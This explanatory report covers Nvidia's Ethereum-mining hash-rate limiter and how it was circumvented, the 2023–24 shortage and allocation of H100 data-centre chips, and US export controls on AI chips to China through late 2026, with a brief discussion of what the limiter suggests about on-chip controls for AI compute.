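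Nvidia put the restriction on the driver because it sells the card outright but only licenses the software. A customer who breaks the licence loses the right to use the driver. The licence also forbids commercial hosting. It doesn't define "data centre", and Nvidia told The Register that it would contact users whose breaches it learned of and deal with them case by case.

Nvidia said gaming cards were not built to run day and night in crowded racks, which is true but applies equally to a mining warehouse. Money seems a likelier motive, since Nvidia's V100 accelerator cost over $9,000 and a high-end gaming card $699. The V100 was much faster, but a technician at an academic medical research facility told The Register that much of the facility's work didn't need the extra precision. The technician also said the change could expose researchers to legal threats. Nvidia answered that it did not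 intend to stop researchers using gaming cards on a small scale. The clause probably mattered more to AI than anything Nvidia later did about mining, because it discouraged large cloud companies from renting out cheap gaming cards.

### The mining limiter

In February 2021 Nvidia announced that the driver for its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the card's hash rate by about half (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). Under Wilson's formula for what a miner should pay, halving a card's hash rate halves its value. A miner willing to pay $1,300 for an ordinary RTX 3080 should therefore offer only $650 for a limited one, which is less than the list price. But the value also depends on the price of ether, and a doubling of that price would cancel the effect.

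Nvidia didn't publish the details of how its limiter worked, but Ethereum mining has a pattern that is easy to recognise. The card spends nearly all its time fetching data from random places in its memory, as fast as the memory allows, which games and most other programs don't do. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, had not seen the limiter slow anything except Ethereum mining.

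In March 2021 Nvidia weakened the limiter by mistake when it released a developer driver without the complete code (AnandTech, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). Nvidia withdrew the driver, and from May it shipped RTX 3060s whose firmware would not work with older drivers. It also extended the limiter to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards under the name Lite Hash Rate. Cards customers already owned kept their full speed (Wuebbling, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). Nvidia left out the RTX 3090 because its high price already made it less attractive to miners.

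In August 2021 the makers of the mining program NBMiner found a way to recover about 70% of the full hash rate. In May 2022 NiceHash, a company that runs a market for mining power, released software that recovered all of it on most models. The full restriction on the RTX 3080 therefore lasted about three months, and a partial one lasted about nine more.

The limiter had no obvious effect on prices. The RTX 3060 had it from the start, yet in November 2021 the card was still selling for more than twice its $329 list price. The price might have been even higher without the limiter. Gamers alone may also have been willing to pay that much, in which case even a perfect limiter would not have brought the price down to $329.

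Nvidia also offered miners separate cards, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP) line. It said that these used chips that fell below the standard for gaming cards, so making them would not reduce the supply for gamers. Even the fastest, the 90HX, made only 86 million guesses a second on 320 watts, whereas an RTX 3080 made 98 million on 224 watts, according to Smith's comparison in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*. CMP cards also had no display outputs, so miners couldn't later sell them to gamers. Smith points out that used mining cards had added to a glut in 2018, and that Nvidia wanted to avoid another. Nvidia reported CMP sales of $550 million in the year to January 2022, compared with about $12.5 billion for gaming products.

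In May 2022 the US securities regulator, the SEC (2022), announced that Nvidia would pay a $5.5 million penalty over its disclosures during the earlier mining boom. The SEC found that Nvidia had failed to tell investors, in two quarterly reports for its 2018 financial year, that mining was a significant part of the growth in its gaming sales. Nvidia neither admitted nor denied the findings. ZDNet's *SEC issues Nvidia $5.5m fine over inadequate cryptomining disclosures* reported the SEC's finding that senior managers had wanted to sell to miners while protecting the gaming business. Nvidia said in 2021 that it couldn't accurately track its buyers, but by the SEC's account it knew during the earlier boom that miners were buying a great many of its cards.

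### How the shortage ended

Ether fell from about $4,800 in November 2021 to about $1,000 by June 2022, which eliminated most of the income from mining. Miners also had less time to earn back the price of a card, because Ethereum's developers had long planned to replace mining with proof of stake, in which people put down a deposit of ether to help maintain the record of transactions. The network made this change, known as the Merge, on 15 September 2022, and from that day nobody could earn ether with a graphics card. A card bought in June 2022 therefore had only about three months of Ethereum mining ahead of it, which limited the "days of mining" in Wilson's formula.

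Most of the fall in card prices came before the Merge. Tom's Hardware reported a steady decline in early 2022, and by late summer used RTX 3080s were selling on eBay for less than the $699 list price, after averaging $1,661 on StockX a year earlier. The RTX 3090 Ti, which Nvidia launched at $1,999 in March 2022, cost about $1,100 at Best Buy within five months. Weaker demand from miners, improved supply and falling demand for PCs as the pandemic boom faded all contributed, but their effects are hard to separate because they came at the same time.

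The shortage then became a glut. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell from $3.62 billion in the quarter ending in May 2022 to $2.04 billion and then $1.57 billion in the next two quarters. Nvidia cut shipments so that shops could clear their stock, and took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for excess inventory of gaming and data-centre products. EVGA announced the day after the Merge that it would stop making graphics cards, and blamed its relationship with Nvidia.

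In October Nvidia removed the mining limiter without mentioning it in the notes for the new driver. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) called this a last-ditch effort to clear old stock. That seems unlikely, because miners had no reason to buy. PC Gamer tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a surviving offshoot of Ethereum (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*) and found that its hash rate rose from 75 million to 103 million guesses a second, still far too low to make a profit.

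### What the shortage meant for people working on AI

Resale records give the price of a card but not what the buyer wanted it for, so they don't show how many students or researchers paid extra or gave up on buying one. It is easier to work out what they could have done with a card. The table lists some downloadable language models of the period and the memory their weights need at 16 bits per parameter. Compressing such models to 4 bits is routine now but was not yet common then.

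| Model | Released | Parameters | Memory for weights | Smallest RTX 30 setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest) | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | One 8 GB card |
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | 5.4 GB | One 8 GB card |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 12 GB | One RTX 3090 (24 GB) |
| GPT-NeoX | February 2022 | 20 billion | 40 GB | Two RTX 3090s |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 352 GB | Fifteen RTX 3090s |

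Training a model typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with two for running it. An RTX 3090 could therefore train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters. That was enough for coursework and much academic research, but such a model was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. Access to the strongest language models depended more on company decisions than on card prices. Nobody outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft could run GPT-3 on their own hardware, because OpenAI had not released the weights.

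The cheapest card, the RTX 3060, was also more useful than it looked because it had 12 GB of memory, more than the 10 GB of the original RTX 3080. It was a good choice for a student on a small budget, who might then have waited nine months for one at list price. Meanwhile, the student could use an older card, rent a GPU by the hour or work on Google's free Colab service, which limited how long a job could run. The shortage probably caused many such delays and extra costs without making the work impossible.

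The shortage was also over, or nearly over, when Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions, was the first open model that large numbers of people wanted to run at home, and it needed less than 10 GB of memory. If it had come out a year earlier, its users would have been bidding against miners for the same cards.

### What the limiter suggests about controls on AI chips

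Researchers have proposed building controls into AI chips. Nvidia's limiter is a rare example of a chip maker restricting one use of a product it sold to the general public. It shows that a company can add such a restriction within months of deciding to, apparently without spoiling other uses. The limiter also held up for a while against people with a strong reason to break it. At the mining income of January 2021, halving the hash rate of an RTX 3080 would have cost its owner about $3.50 a day, or $35,000 a day for a business with 10,000 cards.

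Forbidden AI training would be much harder to recognise than Ethereum mining. Mining was one fixed procedure, and miners could not change it without producing answers the network would reject. Training a dangerous model involves the same kinds of calculation as training a harmless one, and engineers can arrange those calculations in many ways. A chip that slowed all large training jobs would avoid this problem, but it would restrict a hospital's model as well as a reckless company's.

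Miners got around the limiter quickly, but this is limited evidence against on-chip controls. Nvidia added the limiter in a hurry to an existing design, relied partly on software that users install themselves, and then released a driver without it. Engineers who planned a control from the start could probably make it harder to remove. AI accelerators are also mostly in large data centres, which inspectors could visit, whereas gaming cards are spread across millions of homes. But a government that wanted to unlock its accelerators would have far more money and expertise than the developers of mining software.

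Even a well-designed control would not affect chips already in use. Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate limiter left earlier cards at full speed, and a similar rule for AI would take effect only as owners replaced their older accelerators. Nvidia adopted the limiter for commercial reasons and dropped it when those reasons disappeared, so a government that wanted a lasting restriction would have to require it by law and check that the manufacturer kept it in place.

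## The shortage of data-centre chips in 2023 and 2024

In September 2022 Nvidia announced that its H100 accelerator was in production. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by mid-2023 cloud companies, AI laboratories, start-ups and banks were all trying to get H100s. Nvidia increased production quickly but could not fill all the orders. Its revenue in the quarter to January 2024 was $22.1 billion, 265% more than a year earlier (Nvidia, 2024).

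Even the best-connected companies ran short of GPUs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the shortage was delaying new features, and an anonymous source said Microsoft was making its own employees queue for GPUs. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023) collects these accounts and others from cloud executives, founders and engineers. Most of Pascal's sources are unnamed, and Pascal labels some of the claims about Nvidia's motives as speculation.

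### Packaging and memory

TSMC could make H100 processors faster than it could package them. The processor exchanges data with its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through thousands of wires that are too fine for an ordinary circuit board. CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") packaging places the processor and memory on a piece of silicon that carries these wires.

TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in September 2023 that the problem was a shortage of packaging, "not the shortage of AI chips", as Shilov reported in *TSMC* (2023). The company could meet about 80% of its customers' needs, and Liu expected the shortage to last another year and a half. Demand for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging technology, had suddenly tripled, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023).

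The other limit was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is hard to make because a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. Pascal believed that Nvidia bought most or all of the H100's newest memory from SK Hynix, because Samsung and Micron had not yet increased their output. In *Nvidia's Ramp*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2023) also named CoWoS and HBM as the reasons Nvidia couldn't produce more. Extra processors would not have helped without memory and packaging capacity at TSMC. By one estimate Pascal heard, an H100 also took about six months to make, package and test.

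Buyers had few alternatives to Nvidia. AMD's accelerators needed the same kind of packaging, and most AI software relied on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. One cloud executive told Pascal that switching might delay a start-up by two months, long enough to lose to a competitor. An engineer thought the delay would be far shorter. Another executive asked who would risk almost $300 million on 10,000 AMD chips. Buyers' reluctance to switch made Nvidia's decisions about its customers matter more.

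### Waits, prices and deliveries

At the peak, lead times of 36 to 52 weeks were normal for H100 servers, according to T0@st in *NVIDIA AI GPU Customers Reportedly Selling Off Excess Hardware*. Some buyers had shorter waits. *Inside the hunt for AI chips*, an August 2023 column in *The Verge*, put the wait at about six months for those who could place a new order. Pascal thought a start-up ordering 5,000 GPUs might get 2,000 to 4,000 after four or five months and the rest by the sixth.

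The New York Times' *How Nvidia Built a Competitive Moat Around A.I. Chips* reported that an H100 cost from $15,000 to more than $40,000, two to three times as much as the older A100. Most buyers wanted servers with eight H100s, which Pascal priced at $300,000 to $380,000. Pascal thought Nvidia had raised prices to some extent, but that each customer's share still depended on whom Nvidia preferred to supply.

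The best public estimates of who received the chips come from the research firm Omdia, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. The table compares them with Pascal's guesses at what the same companies wanted.

| Buyer | Guess at H100s wanted, August 2023 | Estimated H100s bought in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30,000, plus 50,000 for OpenAI | 150,000 |
| Meta | 25,000 to 100,000 or more | 150,000 |
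| Google | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Amazon | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Oracle | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Tencent | No figure | 50,000 |

These numbers are rough, since every company with a figure in both columns received more than Pascal thought it wanted. The purchases in the table add up to 500,000, which would leave almost nothing for other buyers if they were for the third quarter alone, as the headline implies. They are more likely to be totals for the year.

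Estimates of Nvidia's total output also differ. The *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia would ship about 550,000 H100s in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Sell 550,000 H100 GPUs for AI in 2023*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold 900 tons of H100 GPUs last quarter* reported Omdia's estimate that Nvidia had shipped more than 300,000 in the second quarter, a rate of 1.2 million a year. At $30,000 each, 550,000 H100s would account for about half of the $34 billion increase in Nvidia's revenue that financial year, and 1.2 million would account for slightly more than all of it. Nvidia's revenue from other data-centre products also rose, so the true number was probably between the two.

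### How Nvidia chose its customers

Nvidia set an allocation for each large customer. Most buyers ordered their servers from manufacturers such as Dell or Supermicro, but they still needed Nvidia to release the chips. According to Pascal, if a cloud company asked for 10,000 H100s for its general business, the chips counted against its allocation, but Nvidia might supply them on top of the allocation if they were for a particular AI company that Nvidia liked. Nvidia preferred well-known companies and start-ups whose founders had strong reputations. It also gave more to customers who placed larger orders, paid more in advance and seemed unlikely to default.

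Several reporters concluded that Nvidia also held chips back from potential competitors. Amazon and Google already offered their own AI chips, and Microsoft was developing one. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia was diverting supply from the biggest cloud providers to smaller ones such as CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency mining company in which Nvidia had invested. CoreWeave was the first cloud provider to offer H100s, and by Pascal's count it had booked 35,000 to 40,000 of them when Google's cloud had about 25,000. CoreWeave had about 17,000 GPUs of all kinds at the end of 2022 and more than 250,000 two years later.

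Omdia's figures are only partly consistent with this explanation. Oracle, a much smaller cloud company with no AI chip of its own, received as many H100s as Amazon or Google. But Microsoft was one of the two largest buyers despite its chip project, and Google needed fewer H100s because it could use its own processors. If Nvidia meant to weaken the big cloud companies, the effect was limited, because Microsoft could still get computing power by renting it from CoreWeave, which Nvidia partly owned. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024.

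Nvidia also used the shortage to enter the cloud business. Around the launch of the H100, it asked the large cloud providers to lease it servers containing Nvidia chips, which it would rent to AI developers as DGX Cloud. Microsoft, Google and Oracle agreed, but Amazon refused, according to The Information's *Nvidia Muscles Into Cloud Services Rankling AWS*. Amazon agreed in late 2023, in a deal that also made it the first cloud provider to offer Nvidia's next product. The providers needed H100s, so they were in a weak position to refuse, though nobody has shown that Nvidia threatened to withhold any.

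Nvidia said little in 2023 about how it allocated chips. In February 2024 an analyst asked its managers how they divided chips among customers who competed with one another. "We allocate fairly," the chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. Huang didn't define "fairly", but said that Nvidia avoided sending chips to data centres that weren't ready for them. He also said he liked to allocate chips to a cloud provider and bring it a customer at the same time, which he called a "twofer". The finance chief, Colette Kress, said that long relationships with customers helped with allocation.

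Checking that a data centre is ready makes sense when chips are scarce, because H100s sent to an unfinished site would sit idle. It also favours companies that already have buildings and power. Robison (2024), in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*, noted that Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure its customers. Those who suspected favouritism might order more than they needed or turn to AMD. Some companies were over-ordering, buying GPUs early because they feared a shortage, and this made the shortage worse.

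Few customers complained publicly. Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told the *New York Times* that hardware should not become a "gatekeeper for A.I." Much later, unnamed sources said that Amazon and Google warned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, before revealing new chips of their own because they did not want to lose their supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon and Google tip off Jensen Huang before announcing AI chips*.

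Nvidia said it couldn't track the buyers of its gaming cards, but in 2023 it asked cloud companies which AI company would use its accelerators. Scalpers with fast bots couldn't get into this market, because someone at Nvidia or a cloud company decided on each large order. This was still control in practice rather than in law, but Nvidia already had much of the information a regulator would need to decide who could have a large cluster. It knew less about how people used the chips once a cloud company had them.

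### How clouds rationed capacity

Start-ups usually rented GPUs instead of buying them, so they also faced rationing by cloud providers. Waiting lists were almost a year long in some cases, according to Deccan Herald's *The desperate hunt for AI boom's most indispensable prize*. George Sivulka, who ran the software company Hebbia, had been used to getting more servers whenever he asked. In 2023 his contacts either ignored him or offered a four-month wait, and he started asking customers to put in a word for him.

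Cloud providers preferred customers who would commit for years. The smaller GPU cloud providers typically signed three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million, for between a few hundred and a few thousand GPUs. CoreWeave's contracts usually ran for two to five years on "take-or-pay" terms, so customers paid for the capacity even if they didn't use it. These contracts accounted for 96% of its 2024 revenue, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave's S-1* (2025). On average, CoreWeave collected 15% to 25% of a contract's value in advance.

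For example, 512 H100s at $2 an hour each for three years would cost about $27 million, with a deposit of $4 million to $7 million on CoreWeave's terms. These contracts made sense for the clouds, which were borrowing heavily to buy chips that might soon lose value, but they shut out people with small or occasional needs. Eric Jonas, who had left the University of Chicago to start a drug discovery company, wanted 64 GPUs for six hours at a time. Each session would have cost about $3,100 at the $8 per GPU-hour Amazon was reportedly charging. Jonas could probably have afforded that, but no cloud had the capacity, so he asked friends at trading firms and equipment makers if he could use their GPUs.

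In October 2023 Amazon (2023) introduced Capacity Blocks, a service that let such customers reserve between 8 and 512 H100s for one to 14 days, up to eight weeks in advance. At the speed Meta achieved in training Llama 3, the largest block could train a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens in about five days. The 70-billion-parameter example used earlier would take 25 blocks of that size, each lasting the full 14 days. The service therefore gave small teams a fair chance to experiment, but they still needed a long lease to train a large model.

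### Chips from investors

Some start-ups got chips through their investors, so a start-up with a good idea but no such investor could wait longer than one with a worse idea. Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, and the investor Daniel Gross put together a cluster of more than 2,500 H100s only for companies they had invested in. The venture capital firm Index Ventures arranged for Oracle to supply H100s and A100s free to its youngest companies, some of which had faced waits of nine months. Palazzolo (2023) reported in *All I Want For Christmas is GPUs* that investors were also using chips to persuade sought-after founders to take their money.

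Evan Conrad and Alex Gajewski's start-up had raised less than $1 million, but cloud providers wanted several million in advance for a cluster. To make one available more widely, they founded the San Francisco Compute Group, which would buy 512 H100s with a loan secured on the chips and rent them out for short periods at close to $2 per chip per hour. The whole cluster was to cost about $24 million. Even if every chip were always rented, earning that back at $2 an hour would take 2.7 years, before running costs, so the price seems to have been close to cost. Within two weeks they had more requests than they could ever fill.

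Inflection AI, a start-up that made a chatbot, could get chips in large numbers. It raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others in June 2023, planned to spend at least 95% of the money on GPUs, and announced a cluster of 22,000 H100s that CoreWeave would operate. Nvidia supplied the chips and had invested in both Inflection and CoreWeave.

### The GPU-rich and the GPU-poor

*Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, August 2023) argued that AI developers had split into two groups. The "GPU-rich" were a handful of companies with more than 20,000 A100 or H100 chips, where a single researcher could use hundreds or thousands for a side project. The article listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Elon Musk's X in this group. The "GPU-poor" included most start-ups and open-source researchers, but also well-known companies such as Hugging Face, Databricks and Together.

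Patel and Nishball thought many of the GPU-poor were wasting their time. They criticised researchers for adapting models on cards with too little memory and for competing on flawed leaderboards, and suggested working on better tests and more efficient ways to run models instead. They expected the GPU-poor's commercial work to be mostly irrelevant by the end of 2024, when they forecast that companies would have installed 3.5 million H100s.

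Some companies with fewer chips could still train large models, but more slowly. Patel and Nishball expected the better-known GPU-poor companies to receive thousands of H100s. At Meta's speed, a company could train the 70-billion-parameter example in about three months with 2,000 H100s, or in nine days with 20,000. In those three months, the company with 20,000 could make ten attempts or train one much larger model, which is a big advantage in research because many ideas fail. Having more chips didn't guarantee success, however. Inflection was on the list of GPU-rich companies, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff.

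In *Computational Power and AI* (2023), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, was more concerned about the dominance of hardware suppliers. On that view, even the GPU-rich were vulnerable, because all of them except Google depended mainly on Nvidia.

### How the shortage eased

Supply began to catch up in early 2024. On Nvidia's February earnings call, an analyst noted that lead times had fallen considerably. Some companies were reselling H100s or cutting their orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*. Companies no longer had much reason to buy early for fear of missing out, because unused chips were expensive to keep and services such as Capacity Blocks had made it easier to rent chips when needed.

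Companies training the largest models still wanted more chips than they could get. CIO Dive reported that Huang told investors he expected demand to exceed supply throughout the year. Spare H100s in scattered batches of a few hundred were useful to many start-ups but could not replace a single linked cluster of tens of thousands.

Rental prices for smaller quantities fell sharply. By late 2024 some small clouds and resale sites were offering H100s for around $2 an hour. This was the price the San Francisco Compute Group had hoped to reach in 2023, and about a quarter of what Amazon reportedly charged then. Customers who had signed long contracts during the shortage did not automatically benefit. A start-up that had agreed to pay $4 an hour for 512 H100s over three years still owed about $54 million in total, although it could have rented the same number for half the price by then.

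## Export controls on AI chips since October 2022

In 2023, while Nvidia was choosing among customers for the H100, it could not send the chip to China without a US government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that controls sensitive exports, had introduced this requirement on 7 October 2022. The US government was therefore deliberately restricting Chinese companies' supply, and more production in Taiwan would not end their shortage.

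BIS explained its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the October 2022 rule. It wanted to keep China from using advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It expected AI models trained on such chips to help with all of these. BIS reviews license applications for China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it will usually refuse them.

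TSMC makes most of these chips outside the United States. The US claims authority over them through its foreign direct product rules, which cover certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Advanced chip factories can hardly avoid using such tools, so the controls reach nearly every leading AI chip, whoever designs it.

### The test of connection speed, and why BIS dropped it

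The 2022 rule had one limit for calculating speed and another for connection speed, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. BIS now calls its measure of calculating speed total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits.

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually do twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about the same either way. Nvidia's A100 does 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the limit at 4,800, just low enough to cover the A100.

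The limit for connections was 600 gigabytes a second, the speed at which A100s exchange data. This was a reasonable way to identify chips for large training runs, which depend on fast links. But Nvidia could avoid the rule by slowing only the links. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 that connected at 400 gigabytes a second and calculated as fast as the originals. The H800 needed no licence, although its TPP was more than three times the TPP limit. The 50,000 H100s that Omdia counted for Tencent in 2023 were presumably H800s. Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did.

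In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed connection speed from the test. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself, and BIS added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres.

The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the density threshold was meant to stop buyers from matching the performance of one restricted chip by combining several smaller ones. Suppose a designer split an A100, which covers 826 square millimetres, into two equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 2,496, well under the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 6.0. The 2023 rule covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so both chips would need a licence. To avoid the licence requirement, the designer would have to spread the same performance over more silicon, which costs more.

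Export Compliance Daily reported that a lower tier covers chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. According to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), BIS regarded these chips as less powerful but still able to train large AI systems.

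### How a gaming card came under control

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,599 gaming card launched in October 2022, does about 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 5,285, above the limit of 4,800. The 2022 rule did not cover the card because it communicates with other cards only through the computer's ordinary expansion slot, at about 64 gigabytes a second. When BIS dropped the connection test, the RTX 4090 became subject to export controls.

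The 2023 rule exempts gaming chips with a TPP below 4,800. The RTX 4080, the next card down from the RTX 4090, has a TPP of about 3,120, so it stayed on sale in China even though its density is above 8. The RTX 4090 exceeds the TPP limit, but BIS treated it more leniently than an H100. It created an exception that let exporters sell such a card if they notified BIS first and it didn't object.

To stay under the export limit, Nvidia launched a slower version of the RTX 4090 in China in December 2023. The RTX 4090 D has 456 of the units that do most AI arithmetic, compared with 512 in the original. At the same clock speed, it performs 588 trillion operations a second and has a TPP of about 4,707, 2% under the limit. It kept the original's 24 GB of memory, so it could hold the same models and ran them at most 11% more slowly.

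BIS had some reason to be concerned about the RTX 4090, a gaming card, because Chinese workshops were taking the cards apart and fitting slimmer coolers so that several would fit in a server. These servers were poor substitutes for a training cluster but useful for inference.

The table compares these chips and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the second rule. The last two columns show whether each chip met the technical test for a China licence.

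| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Performance density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | None | Licence |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 64 | 8.7 | None | Licence |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 64 | 7.7 | None | None |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | None | None |

Nvidia did the same with its next generation. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, and the RTX 5090 D that Nvidia sold in China in early 2025 had a TPP of about 4,750. Later that year Nvidia replaced the Chinese card with a version with 24 GB of memory instead of 32, which does reduce the size of the model the card can hold.

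### The H20 and the H200

The H20's TPP is just under 2,400 and its density just under 3.2, so it avoids both parts of the 2023 rule's lower tier. The rule no longer restricted link speed, and TPP doesn't measure memory. Nvidia gave the H20 faster links than the A100 and larger, faster memory than the H100. The chip was therefore slow at training for its price but good at inference, which depends heavily on memory speed.

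In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence to export the H20, which left Nvidia with a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted stock. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the sales. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100, so its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20, which the government had blocked from sale to China about eight months earlier.

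BIS put the new policy into law with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register give American buyers priority. An exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them, and total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the amount shipped to users in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely.

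### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

Even if a ban on shipments to China worked perfectly, Chinese companies could still look for chips elsewhere. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system known as the AI diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said the rule would encourage secure and responsible use of AI and advanced chips.

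The rule divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies would face few restrictions, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, would get almost nothing. Most countries were in between, each with a standard allowance of 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Omdia estimated that Microsoft had bought three times that many in 2023. Small orders and approved data-centre companies had separate allowances. The rule also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of the most powerful models.

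Critics argued that the AI Diffusion Rule was too broad and would leave room for foreign competitors (law firm Morrison Foerster, *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*). On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). It gave burdensome regulation and strained diplomatic relations as its reasons, the National Law Review reported. The earlier chip controls stayed in force.

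This left some doubt about whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, such as one in Malaysia, still needed a licence for restricted chips. Companies with a Chinese parent had needed one in many countries outside China since 2023, but the diffusion rule had rewritten the section that contained this requirement, and BIS wasn't enforcing the new section. Sellers who wanted to read the law generously could use this as an excuse. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that the subsidiaries did need a licence, because the requirement was older than the diffusion rule. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, without licences for 18 months, although only a little over 12 months passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance. It also reported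 that Trump officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed.

### Renting chips abroad

Renting chips was a larger gap, and it was almost certainly legal. In 2009 BIS had issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import an H100 could rent one in Singapore or even in the United States. A commenter pointed this out after the 2022 rule, and BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do.

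National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* argues that the diffusion rule would have indirectly closed much of the gap in controls on chip rentals. The rule treated some rentals to Chinese AI developers as likely to result in an illegal export of model weights, and its withdrawal made those rentals legal again. In August 2026, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, a US agency was working out how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

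BIS restricted these rentals in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that before.

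The rule still regulates chips, not the rental service. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one. The requirement also applies if the owner later changes how it uses the chips.

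Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3, that many would take about eight months to train the 70-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier. So the threshold allows experiments and modest services but makes training a very large model impractical. A Chinese company might still rent less than the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres. This would help little with a single training run, but it could work well for inference, which is easy to divide among sites.

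### The rules in December 2026

Exporters still need a licence to send China chips above the 2023 limits or high-bandwidth memory, which BIS added to the controls in December 2024. BIS normally refuses these applications. Morrison Foerster does not list the January policy on H200-class chips among the changes in the November rule, so BIS is presumably still considering applications for those chips case by case.

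Outside China, the November rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule and restored the licence requirement for the country groups that BIS had covered in 2023. It extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that companies there would pass chips on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries, but their suppliers must report the sales.

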